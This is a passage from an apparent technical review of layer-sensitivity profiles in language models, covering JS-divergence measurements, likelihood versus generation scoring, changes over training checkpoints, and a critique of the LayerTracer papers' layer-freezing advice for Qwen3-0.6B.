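The random vector was meant to do as much damage as the targeted change. In Qwen2.5-7B the two were close, at 0.231 for the random vector and 0.234 for the targeted change. In Mistral-7B the random vector did about 40 per cent more damage than intended, at 0.080 against 0.057. In the other six models, the control vector had a fixed length and was not matched for damage. No model distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones better than chance, so there was no apparent success to check against the control.

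To rank layers by sensitivity, a researcher has to fix the size of the disturbance and measure how much the output shifts. The size is better set as a fixed fraction of the hidden state's length than as a fixed length, since hidden states tend to grow with depth. Matching disturbances by impact can't rank layers, because it makes the output shift equal at every layer. It is suited to testing whether a particular change has an effect that equal general damage does not, such as impairing arithmetic but not spelling.

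### Choosing an answer and writing one

Many tests of layer removal use likelihood scoring, in which the model writes nothing. A program computes the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. In generation tests, the model writes its answer token by token and a program checks the result.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time and found that the layers that appear to matter differ between the two kinds of score. The table lists the largest falls in accuracy they report.

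| Test | Model | Scoring | Largest fall | Most damaging layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Llama-3.1-8B | likelihood | 30 to 50 points | early |
| Looking up a value by its key | Llama-3.1-8B | likelihood | 80 points | first few |
| MathQA, multiple-choice mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | likelihood | 6 to 8 points | early, with some damage in the middle |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | generation | over 50 points | include 6, 23 and 35 |

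Layer 35 is the last layer of Qwen3-8B. Removing middle or late layers of Llama made almost no difference to its accuracy on HellaSwag, and sometimes raised it slightly.

These rows differ in task as well as in scoring, so we can't separate the two effects. Song and colleagues provide a better comparison by scoring one benchmark, MMLU, in three ways. Under both likelihood methods, performance fell mainly when they removed the earliest layers. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. This held for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

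*The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that likelihood scores can miss damage that appears when a model writes its own answers. The study set half of Qwen3-8B's weights to zero, rather than removing layers, and compared its answers to the same questions in nine languages before and after. On average, the model lost 21% of the accuracy it could lose when it wrote its answers, and 5% when a program scored four options by likelihood.

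Many of the lost answers had dropped only a few ranks. On some questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both formats, the damaged model could still pick the right option but could no longer write it. For these questions, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5. Such an answer still ranks above three wrong options, but below the top token in the whole vocabulary. When the model always took its top token, accuracy fell from 46.9 to 37.8 per cent, but the share of questions with a correct answer among ten random samples fell only from 57.0 to 56.3 per cent.

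Long answers add a second problem, because one wrong token can spoil everything after it. If each token had an independent 1 per cent chance of ruining the solution, only 37 per cent of 100-token solutions would avoid such an error.

Removing layers can impair a model's arithmetic as well as its ability to sustain a long solution. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from three models and saw sharp drops in mathematics and coding at particular layers, while summaries mostly held up. They then tested Llama-3.1-8B on 200 short arithmetic problems, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and looked only at the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle still lowered both the probability of the correct token and the share of problems on which it ranked first.

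Retraining doesn't close the gap between multiple-choice and generation tests. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama's layers and trained the rest on answers from the intact model. The retrained model kept about 90 per cent of the original score on multiple-choice tests and 63.4 per cent on generation tests.

A JS profile on fixed text falls somewhere between these tests. It can detect a correct token slipping from first place to third, which a multiple-choice score may miss, but it can't detect errors that build up as the model writes. Perplexity can also understate the damage. Removing layer 17 of Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by only 2.5 per cent, but Garcia found that accuracy on LAMBADA, which requires the exact last word of a passage, fell from 66.2 to 49.6 per cent.

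### A procedure for measuring a profile

The following steps measure a sensitivity profile for a model with L layers on N passages.

1. Choose the text and the positions. Use passages of equal length from every kind of text the conclusion is meant to cover. Decide in advance whether to score every position or only some, such as the first token of each answer.
2. Run the intact model once on each passage and store its output. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, the full distributions at 4,608 positions take about 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Storing the last hidden states takes about 75 megabytes, and the output head can recompute the distributions from them.
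3. Disturb one layer, run the same tokens again, and restore the layer before moving to the next. Record exactly what the disturbance was. A trial run with a disturbance of size zero should give a divergence of zero, apart from rounding.
4. At each position, compute the JS divergence between the intact and disturbed distributions over the whole vocabulary. Record whether the top token changed as well.
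5. Average over the positions in each passage, then over passages. With T positions per passage, p(n, t) for the intact distribution at position t of passage n, and q(n, t, ℓ) for the one with layer ℓ disturbed,

   d(n, ℓ) = (1/T) Σ JS( p(n, t), q(n, t, ℓ) ), summed over t

   S(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ d(n, ℓ), summed over n

6. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole passages. Draw N passages at random with replacement, recompute the profile, and repeat about 1,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the values for a layer give its interval. To compare two layers, resample the difference between them, because both were measured on the same passages.

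The last step has to use whole passages instead of single positions because neighbouring tokens share a topic and a style. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, the 4,608 predictions per layer came from 18 passages, so they carry much less information than 4,608 independent predictions would. Ferrara likewise resampled benchmark questions and kept all the runs on a question together.

For N passages and a model with L layers, the procedure takes N intact forward passes and N more for each layer, or N(L + 1) in total. With 100 passages and 32 layers, that is 3,300 forward passes. Starting each disturbed run from the stored hidden state just below the disturbed layer roughly halves the computation.

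Testing pairs of layers takes more passes. GPT-2 Medium has 276 pairs, and each needs two replacement runs and one interchange run, so each prompt takes 829 passes, including the intact one. Testing only neighbouring layers reduces this to 70. Scoring written answers also takes many passes, because the model needs one for every token it writes.

### Errors that can reorder the layers

To save memory, a researcher might keep only the few most probable tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. This can completely hide a large shift in the model's predictions. Suppose the intact model gives "fish", "help" and "memories" probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and a disturbance changes them to 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55. The JS divergence between the two distributions is 0.124 nats, and the top token has changed. But if the researcher keeps only the intact model's top two tokens, both distributions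 rescale to 0.78 and 0.22, and the measured divergence is zero.

Keeping each model's own top two tokens causes the opposite error. "Help" appears in the intact list but not in the disturbed one, and treating its missing probability as zero makes KL infinite. If storage forces some truncation, it is safer to keep the tokens that rank highly in either distribution and combine the rest into a single "other" token, which can underestimate KL but never overestimate it.

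A few unusual prompts can also skew an average. For the closest pair in GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found a mean of 0.036 nats but a maximum of 0.25 on a single prompt, and traced the difference to prompts with unusual tokens. Ranking the pairs by mean or by maximum gave much the same order, but this might not hold in other models, so a profile should also report the median and the highest values. Using JS limits the problem, because one prompt in 100 can add at most 0.007 nats to the mean.

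Leaving out non-finite values makes a profile understate sensitivity where the model is most fragile. In one analysis of Qwen3-8B, Garcia excluded three pairs of neighbouring layers whose replacement KL was not finite. Two of those pairs included layer 6, and removing that layer alone raised perplexity by 74 per cent.

More passages reduce random error but can't correct for a narrow choice of text. In GPT-2 Medium, distances measured on 20 Wikipedia passages differed from those measured on 500 by up to 17.8 per cent, and distances measured on 100 differed by up to 6.6 per cent. Even with all 500, the closest neighbouring layers were 1 and 2, whereas on the mixed prompts they were 4 and 5. Garcia suggests that code, dialogue and poetry require early-layer processing that uniform prose does not.

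Agreement between two similar kinds of text is therefore only mildly reassuring. When Qwen3-8B's layers were ranked by how much removing each one harmed its predictions, the rankings for Wikipedia and film reviews were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.985, but both are English prose. Su and colleagues found middle layers that hardly mattered for Wikipedia text but were essential for MMLU. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) scored layers by their effect on accuracy and found that the score's usefulness for pruning depended heavily on which questions were used. Even so, a ranking based on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, worked well for most of the other tasks.

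## Does the profile change as a model is trained?

Most sensitivity profiles describe a model at one point, usually the end of training. When researchers repeat the measurement during training, the ranking of layers by sensitivity mostly stays the same, but the effect of skipping a given layer can grow or shrink a lot. A layer's score can rise because the layer now adds a larger update, so a higher score doesn't by itself mean that the rest of the model has become more fragile.

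### The order of the layers mostly persists

Tao and colleagues measured the profiles of five openly released models at five checkpoints each, from about 10 per cent of the way through training to the end. The models were OLMo-2 in three sizes (1B, 7B and 13B), SmolLM2 1.7B and Pythia 1.4B. They ran all five on Wikipedia text, and three of them also on worked mathematics problems and short programs. This gave 11 combinations of model and text, 55 profiles and 1,290 measurements, each for one skipped layer at one checkpoint. In this part of the study, they scored each layer by the share of positions at which skipping it changed the top token.

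The rank correlation between two checkpoints' profiles is 1 if both put the layers in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation fell from 0.906 for adjacent checkpoints to 0.831 for those two steps apart, 0.730 for those three steps apart, and 0.675 for the first and last. Correlations between the first and last checkpoints ranged from 0.380, for OLMo-2 1B on mathematics, to 0.785, for OLMo-2 7B.

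Averaged over layers, the scores rose in eight of the 11 combinations and fell in the other three, all of which involved OLMo-2 7B. The 20 per cent of layers that changed most accounted for a median of 65.5 per cent of the total absolute change.

Some of that concentration arises because the layers were chosen for having changed the most. Tao and colleagues therefore used half of the passages to choose the layers and the other half to measure their share of the change. The share was still 51 to 54 per cent in OLMo-2 1B and 77 to 87 per cent in SmolLM2, whereas randomly chosen layers would account for 21 to 23 per cent. In nine of the 11 combinations, the first third of the measured layers changed more than the middle or the last third.

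The changes were also very similar on all three kinds of text. In the three models that processed all of them, the average pattern of change on two kinds predicted the pattern on the third with a median correlation of 0.944. It therefore seems unlikely that the layers changed mainly because the models were learning a particular skill, such as writing code. Tao and colleagues do not identify a cause.

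The ranking of layers by sensitivity can stay fairly stable overall even when the group of least sensitive layers changes a lot. The table gives the results on Wikipedia text. Its last two columns show how many layers in the most sensitive fifth and the least sensitive fifth at the first checkpoint were still in the same group at the last.

| Model | Change in average score (points) | Rank correlation, first to last | Most sensitive layers retained | Least sensitive layers retained |
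|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | +2.4 | 0.675 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OLMo-2 7B | −1.5 | 0.785 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| OLMo-2 13B | +1.9 | 0.716 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | +7.0 | 0.639 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | +4.0 | 0.649 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Layers with low scores often have nearly equal scores, so a small change or a different sample of text can reorder them. In SmolLM2, though, sampling explains only part of the change in which layers are least sensitive. The least sensitive layers measured on two halves of the Wikipedia passages overlapped by 80 per cent at the same checkpoint, but by only 30 per cent when one half was measured at the first checkpoint and the other at the last.

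Layers chosen for skipping early in training may still be nearly as good a choice at the end. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers (numbered from 0), the two least sensitive layers were 5 and 7 early in training and 8 and 9 at the end. At the end of training, skipping layer 5 or 7 changed the model's top predicted token only 0.79 percentage points more often, on average, than skipping layer 8 or 9.

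### The first tenth of training

Tao and colleagues' five-checkpoint comparison starts a tenth of the way through training, and other measurements suggest that much changes before then. Kim and Lim tracked the part of neighbouring layers' computation that appears only when the layers run together, and divided its length by the length of the last layer's update. In Pythia-410M, this ratio rose from 0.35 at initialisation to 0.62 for pairs of layers, and from 0.02 to 0.98 for runs of six. In Pythia-1.4B, the ratios began to rise after about 2 billion tokens of training, while Tao and colleagues' first checkpoint for that model comes at roughly 30 billion.

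*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed OLMo-2 1B at a finer scale, measuring how consistently the model used the same internal components across examples of a task. For the five tasks tested, this reuse was between 44 and 67 per cent during the first 32 billion tokens. Most of the later decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens, and reuse then stayed at or below 26 per cent for the rest of the main training stage. The first profile of this model comes a tenth of the way through a run of about 4 trillion tokens, at about the end of that decline. The persistent order has therefore been found only in the last nine tenths of the main stage, and it may be much less stable before that.

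Tao and colleagues' OLMo-2 profiles all come from the main stage of training. The models then train on a smaller set of curated data, and in this phase the 1B model's accuracy on addition jumped from 2 to 37 per cent. The profiles therefore can't show whether such a jump in ability changes which layers are sensitive.

### A larger update or a more fragile model?

The effect of skipping a layer depends on the size of the missing update and on how the layers above it respond, and either can change during training.

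To separate them, Tao and colleagues first measured the size of the missing update relative to the hidden state:

r(ℓ) = RMS( h(ℓ−1) − h(ℓ) ) / RMS( h(ℓ) )

RMS (root mean square) is the square root of the average squared entry of a vector. Bypassing a layer removes its update, which changes the state by h(ℓ−1) − h(ℓ). If the state after the layer has an RMS of 2 and the update has an RMS of 0.8, r is 0.8/2 = 0.4.

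They then disturbed the early and final checkpoints by the same relative amount:

r*(γ) = γ · min( r early, r final )

The researchers set r* separately for each token and layer, and tested strengths γ of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For example, if a layer's relative update is 0.4 at an early checkpoint and 0.6 at the final one, then at γ = 0.5 both receive a disturbance of 0.2, which removes half of the layer's update at the early checkpoint and a third at the final one. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the JS divergence from the intact output measures their response to a disturbance of that size.

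Tao and colleagues ran this experiment at two points in training for each of two models. For Pythia-160M, they used six separately trained copies and compared step 14,000 with step 143,000. For OLMo-2 7B, they used a single training run and compared the model after 391 billion tokens with the model after 3,896 billion. The table gives averages over the tested layers, with the matched response also averaged over the four strengths.

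| Measurement | Pythia-160M, early | Pythia-160M, final | OLMo-2 7B, early | OLMo-2 7B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JS when the layer is skipped | 0.0723 | 0.1216 | 0.0233 | 0.0180 |
| Relative size of the missing update | 0.3946 | 0.5927 | 0.3925 | 0.3915 |
| JS at matched size | 0.0290 | 0.0264 | 0.0064 | 0.0062 |

In Pythia, skipping a layer shifted the output 68 per cent more at the end of training than early on, but the update that skipping removed had also grown by half. For disturbances of matched size, the response fell by 9 per cent over the same period. The profile therefore rose because the updates grew, while the later layers became slightly less responsive by this average.

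A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. For small disturbances, JS grows with about the square of their size. If the later layers hadn't changed, an update 1.5 times as large would therefore raise JS by a factor of about 2.26, from 0.072 to 0.163 nats, well above the 0.122 the researchers measured. But skipping a whole layer is not a small disturbance, so this is only a plausibility check.

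Less decisive predictions don't seem to explain the rise in the profile either. A model will look more sensitive if its top two tokens have close scores more often. To control for this, Tao and colleagues sorted positions into five groups by the gap between those scores, with the same boundaries at both checkpoints, and found that JS rose in every group.

### The effect of strength and direction

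The fall in Pythia's matched response is an average over four strengths, and it doesn't hold at all of them:

| Strength γ | Change in matched JS, early to final | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.0013 | +0.0009 to +0.0018 |
| 0.50 | +0.0001 | −0.0007 to +0.0009 |
| 0.75 | −0.0033 | −0.0053 to −0.0016 |
| 1.00 | −0.0086 | −0.0141 to −0.0046 |

The later layers became more responsive to weak disturbances and less responsive to strong ones. The average change is negative because strong disturbances produce larger JS values and so count for more. An experiment with only weak disturbances would have supported the conclusion that the later layers had become more fragile.

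Pythia's updates grew during training, so a full-strength disturbance matched to the smaller of the two updates often removes the early checkpoint's whole update but only about two thirds of the final checkpoint's. The final model then keeps part of what the layer computed, which could explain some of its weaker response.

In OLMo-2 7B, the effect of skipping a layer fell by 23 per cent, while the average size of the skipped update hardly changed and the matched response fell by only 3 per cent. These averages leave most of the fall unexplained. Updates may have shrunk in the layers the output depends on most and grown elsewhere, which would lower the effect of skipping a layer without changing the average update size. The model's sensitivity fell most near the front of the measured range, which would fit this explanation, but the averages can't confirm it.

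Kim and Lim found that layers come to depend on each other more during training. This need not conflict with the results for Pythia, because Kim and Lim scale the joint part only by the last layer's update. If an earlier layer adds a larger update, the last layer's input changes more, and the joint part can grow even if the last layer is no more responsive than before. Their measurements also start at initialisation and, for Pythia, end at step 64,000, so they include the early period that the matched comparison misses.

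Tao and colleagues also tested whether Pythia's later layers learn to cancel the effect of a missing update. If they do, they should shrink this disturbance more than others of equal size. The researchers compared it with random vectors at right angles to it and with the missing update from another position in the same passage. By the end of training, the later layers shrank the real missing update about 3 per cent more than the random vectors but about 3 per cent less than the one from another position. This doesn't meet the researchers' preset criterion for targeted compensation, which required a larger difference, in the same direction, from both controls.

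It is uncertain how far these results extend to larger models. The six Pythia-160M runs differ in their random starting weights and in the order of the training data. JS on skipping a layer rose in all six, and the matched response fell in five, so the Pythia result is unlikely to be specific to one run. But Pythia-160M is a very small model, with ten tested layers, and only one run of each larger model was tested. A second OLMo-2 7B, trained from different starting weights, might change at different layers.

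### After instruction tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning

All of these measurements use fixed text, so they can't show which layers a model needs in order to write a correct solution. They also stop before post-training, the later training that turns a raw next-token predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, addressed both points. They took Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in four versions each:

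- the base model, with no post-training
- a version tuned to follow instructions
- a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means trained on a stronger model's output
- a version trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check

They zeroed one layer at a time and had the model write out its answers to 1,000 problems from GSM8K, 500 harder ones from MATH500, and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA.

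Removing layer 23 lowered Qwen's accuracy on mathematics the most, with smaller falls when nearby layers were removed. For Llama, removing layer 15 or layer 18 had the largest effect. Removing one of these critical layers lowered accuracy by 60 to 80 per cent. The same layers were critical in all four versions of each model, and across all five difficulty levels and all seven subject areas of MATH500. Removing layer 1 of Qwen or either of the first two layers of Llama left the models unable to write coherent text.

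On TriviaQA, the largest drops were only 10 to 30 per cent, and no layer stood out. Nepal and colleagues first concluded that factual recall has no critical layers, but the later conference version of *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* says only that the drops were relatively smaller.

Part of the contrast may come from the form of the answers. One wrong number can ruin a long mathematics solution, whereas a trivia answer is only a few words long, and the researchers marked a response correct if it contained the expected answer. So a layer whose removal caused occasional errors of every kind would look more important for mathematics than for trivia. But this wouldn't explain why the damage to mathematics peaks so sharply at one or two layers.

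The published examples of wrong answers suggest that "mathematical reasoning" may be too broad a name for what the critical layers contribute. In one problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the model has to find how many hours 120 pages will take. Qwen without layer 23 and Llama without layer 15 both chose the right steps but made arithmetic errors. Qwen correctly calculated that Joy reads 0.4 pages per minute, then divided 120 by 0.4 and got 2,400 instead of 300. Llama calculated 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96. This is only one problem, but it fits the finding of Shrestha and colleagues that removing middle layers of Llama damages even one-step predictions of short sums.

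Nepal and colleagues also zeroed attention and the feed-forward network separately in the critical layers of the instruction-tuned models. In Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, both contributed to the fall in accuracy. In Llama's layer 18, removing the feed-forward network lowered accuracy about as much as removing the whole layer, while removing attention had very little effect.

To explore why these layers matter, they grouped the hidden states of all the tokens in a long mathematics prompt into 50 clusters at each layer and measured how closely the clusters matched those at the first layer. They used normalised mutual information, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It dropped sharply between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama, and both ranges include the critical layers. It stayed nearly flat for a trivia prompt.

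They suggest that early layers group similar tokens together, such as numbers with numbers, and that the critical layers relate different kinds of token to each other. But they analyzed only one prompt per task, and they present the analysis only as a source of hypotheses. They also note that the trivia prompt contains fewer kinds of token, so its groupings could change less.

The evidence on distillation is a little more mixed. Song and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and from DeepSeek's distilled version while the models solved GSM8K problems step by step. Both models lost 60 points or more without certain early or middle layers, in line with Nepal and colleagues, but the distilled model held up slightly better when some of the deeper layers were removed. Song and colleagues conclude that distillation spreads reasoning ability more evenly over depth. The two accounts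 are compatible if distillation keeps the same layers most critical and makes modest changes elsewhere.

Even an unchanged set of critical layers wouldn't show where post-training made its improvements, because zeroing a layer removes what it learned in pre-training as well as anything it learned later. If a model can't do arithmetic without layer 15, zeroing that layer will make its accuracy collapse whether post-training improved layer 15, improved other layers or changed them all slightly. Song and colleagues came closer to locating the improvements by putting the base model's attention output matrix back into the distilled model one layer at a time. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 6 points, and the losses came from many early and middle layers.

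## Can a sensitivity profile tell which layers to train?

A team with a small budget often takes an openly released model and continues pre-training it on raw text from its own field or language. Training only half of the layers saves time and memory, but the team must choose which half. In 2026, researchers at the Nanhu Research Institute in China tried using sensitivity profiles to make this choice. They published one version of their method, LayerTracer, in April and another in May, with conflicting advice for the same small model.

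### April: train the middle

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LayerTracer*, wanted to imitate what happens to the output when training changes a layer. They masked the output of one layer's attention and added noise, ran the rest of the model, and measured how far the final distribution had moved:

D(ℓ) = JS( p, q(ℓ) )

Here p is the intact distribution and q(ℓ) the one with layer ℓ's attention disturbed. They did this for four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 short prompts built from a collection of antonyms and synonyms. In Qwen3-0.6B, the profile was U-shaped. Disturbing the shallow layers (those near the input) or the deep ones (those near the output) changed the prediction much more than disturbing the middle ones. The profiles of the 8B and 14B models were flatter.

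Wu and colleagues concluded that small models need "boundary protection", which means freezing the sensitive shallow and deep layers and training only the middle ones. They suggested that larger models allow more freedom. They did not train any model to test this.

They also used logit-lens readouts to look for the layer where the model starts to carry out its task. If P(ℓ) is the probability that the readout after layer ℓ gives to the model's eventual top token, then

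ratio(ℓ) = ( P(ℓ) − P(ℓ−1) ) / P(ℓ)

They called the layer with the highest ratio the "task particle". At every model size, the large positive ratios began in the deeper half.

### May: train the shallow half

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, used prompts from the same collection but changed both the disturbance and the statistic. Each prompt consists of examples followed by a query, such as "Example:hot->Cold, big-Small; Query:cold->". After layer ℓ, they set the hidden states of the example tokens to zero and left those of the query alone:

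h̃(ℓ, i) = 0 if token i belongs to the examples

h̃(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ, i) if token i belongs to the query

The remaining layers then ran on these altered states. JS(ℓ) is the divergence between the resulting output and the intact one. Instead of ranking layers by JS(ℓ), the researchers ranked them by its relative change from one layer to the next:

ΔJS(ℓ) = | JS(ℓ) − JS(ℓ−1) | / ( JS(ℓ−1) + ε )

The constant ε prevents division by zero. By this measure, the shallow layers of the 0.6B, 8B and 14B models looked sensitive and the deep layers looked stable. The pattern was similar in Nemotron-12B, which is based on Mamba layers that keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The new advice was to train the shallow half and freeze the deep half.

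Both the profile and the interpretation of sensitivity had changed. In April, sensitivity was a reason to protect a layer from training, but by May it was treated as a sign of plasticity and so a reason to train the layer. Applying the April rule to the May profile would mean freezing the shallow half and training the deep half, the arrangement the May paper argues against.

### Raw and relative JS pick different layers

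An invented series of five JS values shows how much depends on the statistic:

| Layer | JS | Relative change from previous layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | – |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Selecting by raw JS gives layer 1, where the disturbance moves the output most, whereas selecting by relative change gives layer 4, where the disturbance barely moves it. Relative change also gives the drop of 0.01 nats at layer 5 the same weight as the drop of 0.20 nats at layer 2.

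Relative change also gives more weight to rises than to falls, because a fall can score at most 1 while a rise has no upper limit. An increase from 0.01 to 0.05 nats, for example, scores 4. A high ΔJS therefore means that the effect of the disturbance differs sharply between two neighbouring layers, though it may be small at both. Wu and colleagues define ΔJS as an abrupt change in sensitivity, but when they turn to training they treat a high value as high sensitivity.

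### When the query has finished reading

After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the final position, which is part of the query, so zeroing the examples at that point can't change it. JS is therefore exactly zero at the last layer of any model, however fragile that layer is.

If the researcher zeroes the examples just before the last layer, only that layer's attention can still be affected. If the researcher zeroes them after layer 1, nearly the whole network runs without them. A decline in JS with depth therefore shows by which layer the query's position has received the information it needs from the examples. It doesn't show how well a deep layer would withstand changes to its own weights. A deep layer may do essential processing at the query's position and still score close to zero, because this disturbance leaves that position untouched.

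The forced zero also affects the relative measure. A drop from any appreciable JS to zero gives a ΔJS of about 1, the highest possible score for a drop. The last layer would therefore look very sensitive unless JS was already negligible one layer earlier.

Similar disturbances have been used to find out when models stop using information from earlier tokens. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, replaced the hidden states of all earlier tokens with random vectors of the same length. They asked three 32-layer models for the capitals of countries. Accuracy was often near chance if the replacement came early, but matched the intact model's if it came in about the last 30 per cent of the layers. They also replaced the states of "Italy" with those of "France" in a question about Italy's capital. This changed the answer to Paris when done in the first two thirds of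 the network, but the models still answered Rome when it was done in the last third.

Reading ends at different depths for different tasks. When adding single-digit numbers, a model trained for mathematics needed intact earlier states until about the last 10 per cent of its layers. On questions about a passage, Mistral-7B's performance never fully recovered from the random vectors, whichever layer they were inserted at.

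Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, blocked attention to translation examples from a chosen layer onwards. LLaMA-7B no longer needed the examples after about layer 14 of 32 when translating from French to English, and after about layer 18 when translating from English to French. GPT-Neo needed them until about layer 25. They describe this as the point where the model has recognised the task, which is a narrower claim than saying the later layers are stable.

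Another problem is that all ten antonym prompts Wu and colleagues print as examples already contain the expected answer. The query repeats a word from the first pair, so after "hot->Cold", the expected answer to "cold->" is "hot". A model can copy that word from the examples instead of recalling an antonym, and the profile may mostly show the layer at which that copying is complete.

### A threshold that almost every layer passes

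The May version also changed the target-token ratio, by adding ε to the denominator and taking the absolute value:

ratio(ℓ) = | ( P(ℓ) − P(ℓ−1) ) / ( P(ℓ) + ε ) |

The task particle became the set of all layers with a ratio above zero. Since the absolute value of any change is positive, this definition excludes only layers that leave the token's probability exactly unchanged. That almost never happens, so the set includes nearly every layer.

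The case for deep "execution zones" must therefore rest on the size of the ratio, which is hard to interpret. A rise in probability from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 scores 0.6/0.2 = 3. A layer that pushes the model away from its eventual answer can score four times as high as one that makes the opposite change. April's signed ratio avoids this problem, but it gives 0.99 to a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand, which hardly affects the prediction.

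The constant can also make early layers look inactive. It is 10⁻⁶, and many of the roughly 151,000 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary will have probabilities well below that in an early readout. A tenfold rise from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ would score 0.9 without the constant and 0.009 with it. The logit lens is often inaccurate for early states anyway, so a low ratio in an early layer is poor evidence that the layer isn't contributing to the task.

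### Three ways to train Qwen3-0.6B

The May advice, unlike the April advice, came with a training experiment. Wu and colleagues made three copies of Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 28 layers, and trained all the layers in one, only the first 14 in another, and only the last 14 in the third. They trained each copy for one pass over 262 billion tokens of Chinese text, with the same learning rate. The text came from CCI3.0-HQ, a 500-gigabyte collection that Wang, Zhang and colleagues had filtered for quality (*CCI3.0-HQ*, 2024). On eight H200 processors, training took about 141 hours for all layers, 107 for the shallow half and 112 for the deep half.

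The tests were C-Eval and CMMLU, two sets of Chinese multiple-choice questions on academic and general subjects. Wu and colleagues scored the answers by likelihood and by generation. For generation, the correct answer had to appear within the first 16 tokens the model wrote. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Layers trained | C-Eval, generation | C-Eval, likelihood | CMMLU, generation | CMMLU, likelihood |
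|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow half | 29.40 | 29.55 | 28.25 | 28.42 |
| All | 26.62 | 26.32 | 25.11 | 25.27 |
| Deep half | 25.39 | 25.55 | 25.17 | 25.61 |

The copy with only its shallow half trained scored highest in every column, and in each of the four subject groups on both tests. Its lead was largest in social science. On C-Eval's social science questions, it scored 32.07 by generation, compared with 27.19 for the copy with all layers trained and 25.33 for the copy with only its deep half trained.

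Wu and colleagues make two claims about these results that need correcting. They report an average relative gain of 15.72 per cent over training the deep half, across both benchmarks. That figure matches the average for the two C-Eval columns alone, while the average for all four columns is 13.7 per cent. They also describe training the deep half as a clear degradation on CMMLU, but by both methods it scored slightly higher there than training all layers.

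### Close to guessing, and far below the original

The questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25 per cent right. *AC-EVAL* (2024) reports that C is the correct answer for 26.4 per cent of the questions in C-Eval. Always answering C would therefore score about as well as the copy with all layers trained.

*Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) reports that the C-Eval validation set, which Wu and colleagues used, has 1,346 questions. On a set that size, random guessing would, 19 times out of 20, score between about 22.7 and 27.3 per cent. The generation scores for training all layers and for training the deep half are both in this range. The copy with its shallow half trained scored 29.40 per cent, so it was probably doing a little better than chance.

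Its lead over the other copies is less certain. If we treat the answers of different copies as independent, the 95 per cent interval for its lead is −0.6 to 6.2 points over the copy with all layers trained and 0.6 to 7.4 points over the copy with the deep half trained. Because every copy answered the same questions, comparing their answers question by question could narrow these intervals.

The comparison also lacks a score for the model before this training. In its *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), the MNN Team at Alibaba measured the unmodified Qwen3-0.6B-Base at 54.68 per cent on C-Eval and 53.29 per cent on CMMLU. All three trained copies scored 25 to 30 points lower.

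The MNN Team put five worked examples before each question and Wu and colleagues used none, but this difference is unlikely to explain most of the gap. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* reports C-Eval validation scores for six larger models with and without five examples, and the scores were 1.6 to 8.4 points lower without them. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B also scored 44.06 per cent on C-Eval in the MNN Team's tests without any examples, although it could reason in writing before it answered.

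So either the additional training destroyed most of what the model knew, or the evaluation failed to detect that knowledge. If the training destroyed it, the experiment compares how much the model retained under each arrangement rather than how much it learned, and skipping the training would have been better than all three. In that case, freezing the deep half might have protected some old abilities while the shallow half learned nothing useful for these tests.

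The sample outputs fit this reading. One prompt was a sentence that named Washington as the capital of the United States and then turned to New York. The copy whose shallow half was trained wrote that New York was the capital. Wu and colleagues list this among their good cases because the text was more coherent than what the copy whose deep half was trained wrote.

Training only the shallow half gave the lowest final training loss, training all layers gave a higher one, and training only the deep half gave the highest. But a model that can change all its layers can make any change that a model limited to its shallow half can make, so it should be able to reach at least as low a loss. Perhaps the shared learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ suited full training less well. Choosing a learning rate separately for each arrangement might have reduced or removed the shallow half's lead.

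### Repeated tests and other split points

Wu and colleagues support their conclusion with several checks. One is that the same arrangement scores best across the benchmarks and scoring methods. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one set of questions explains the result, but all four columns describe the same three training runs. If the order of the training data happened to favour one copy, it could have raised that copy's score in every column.

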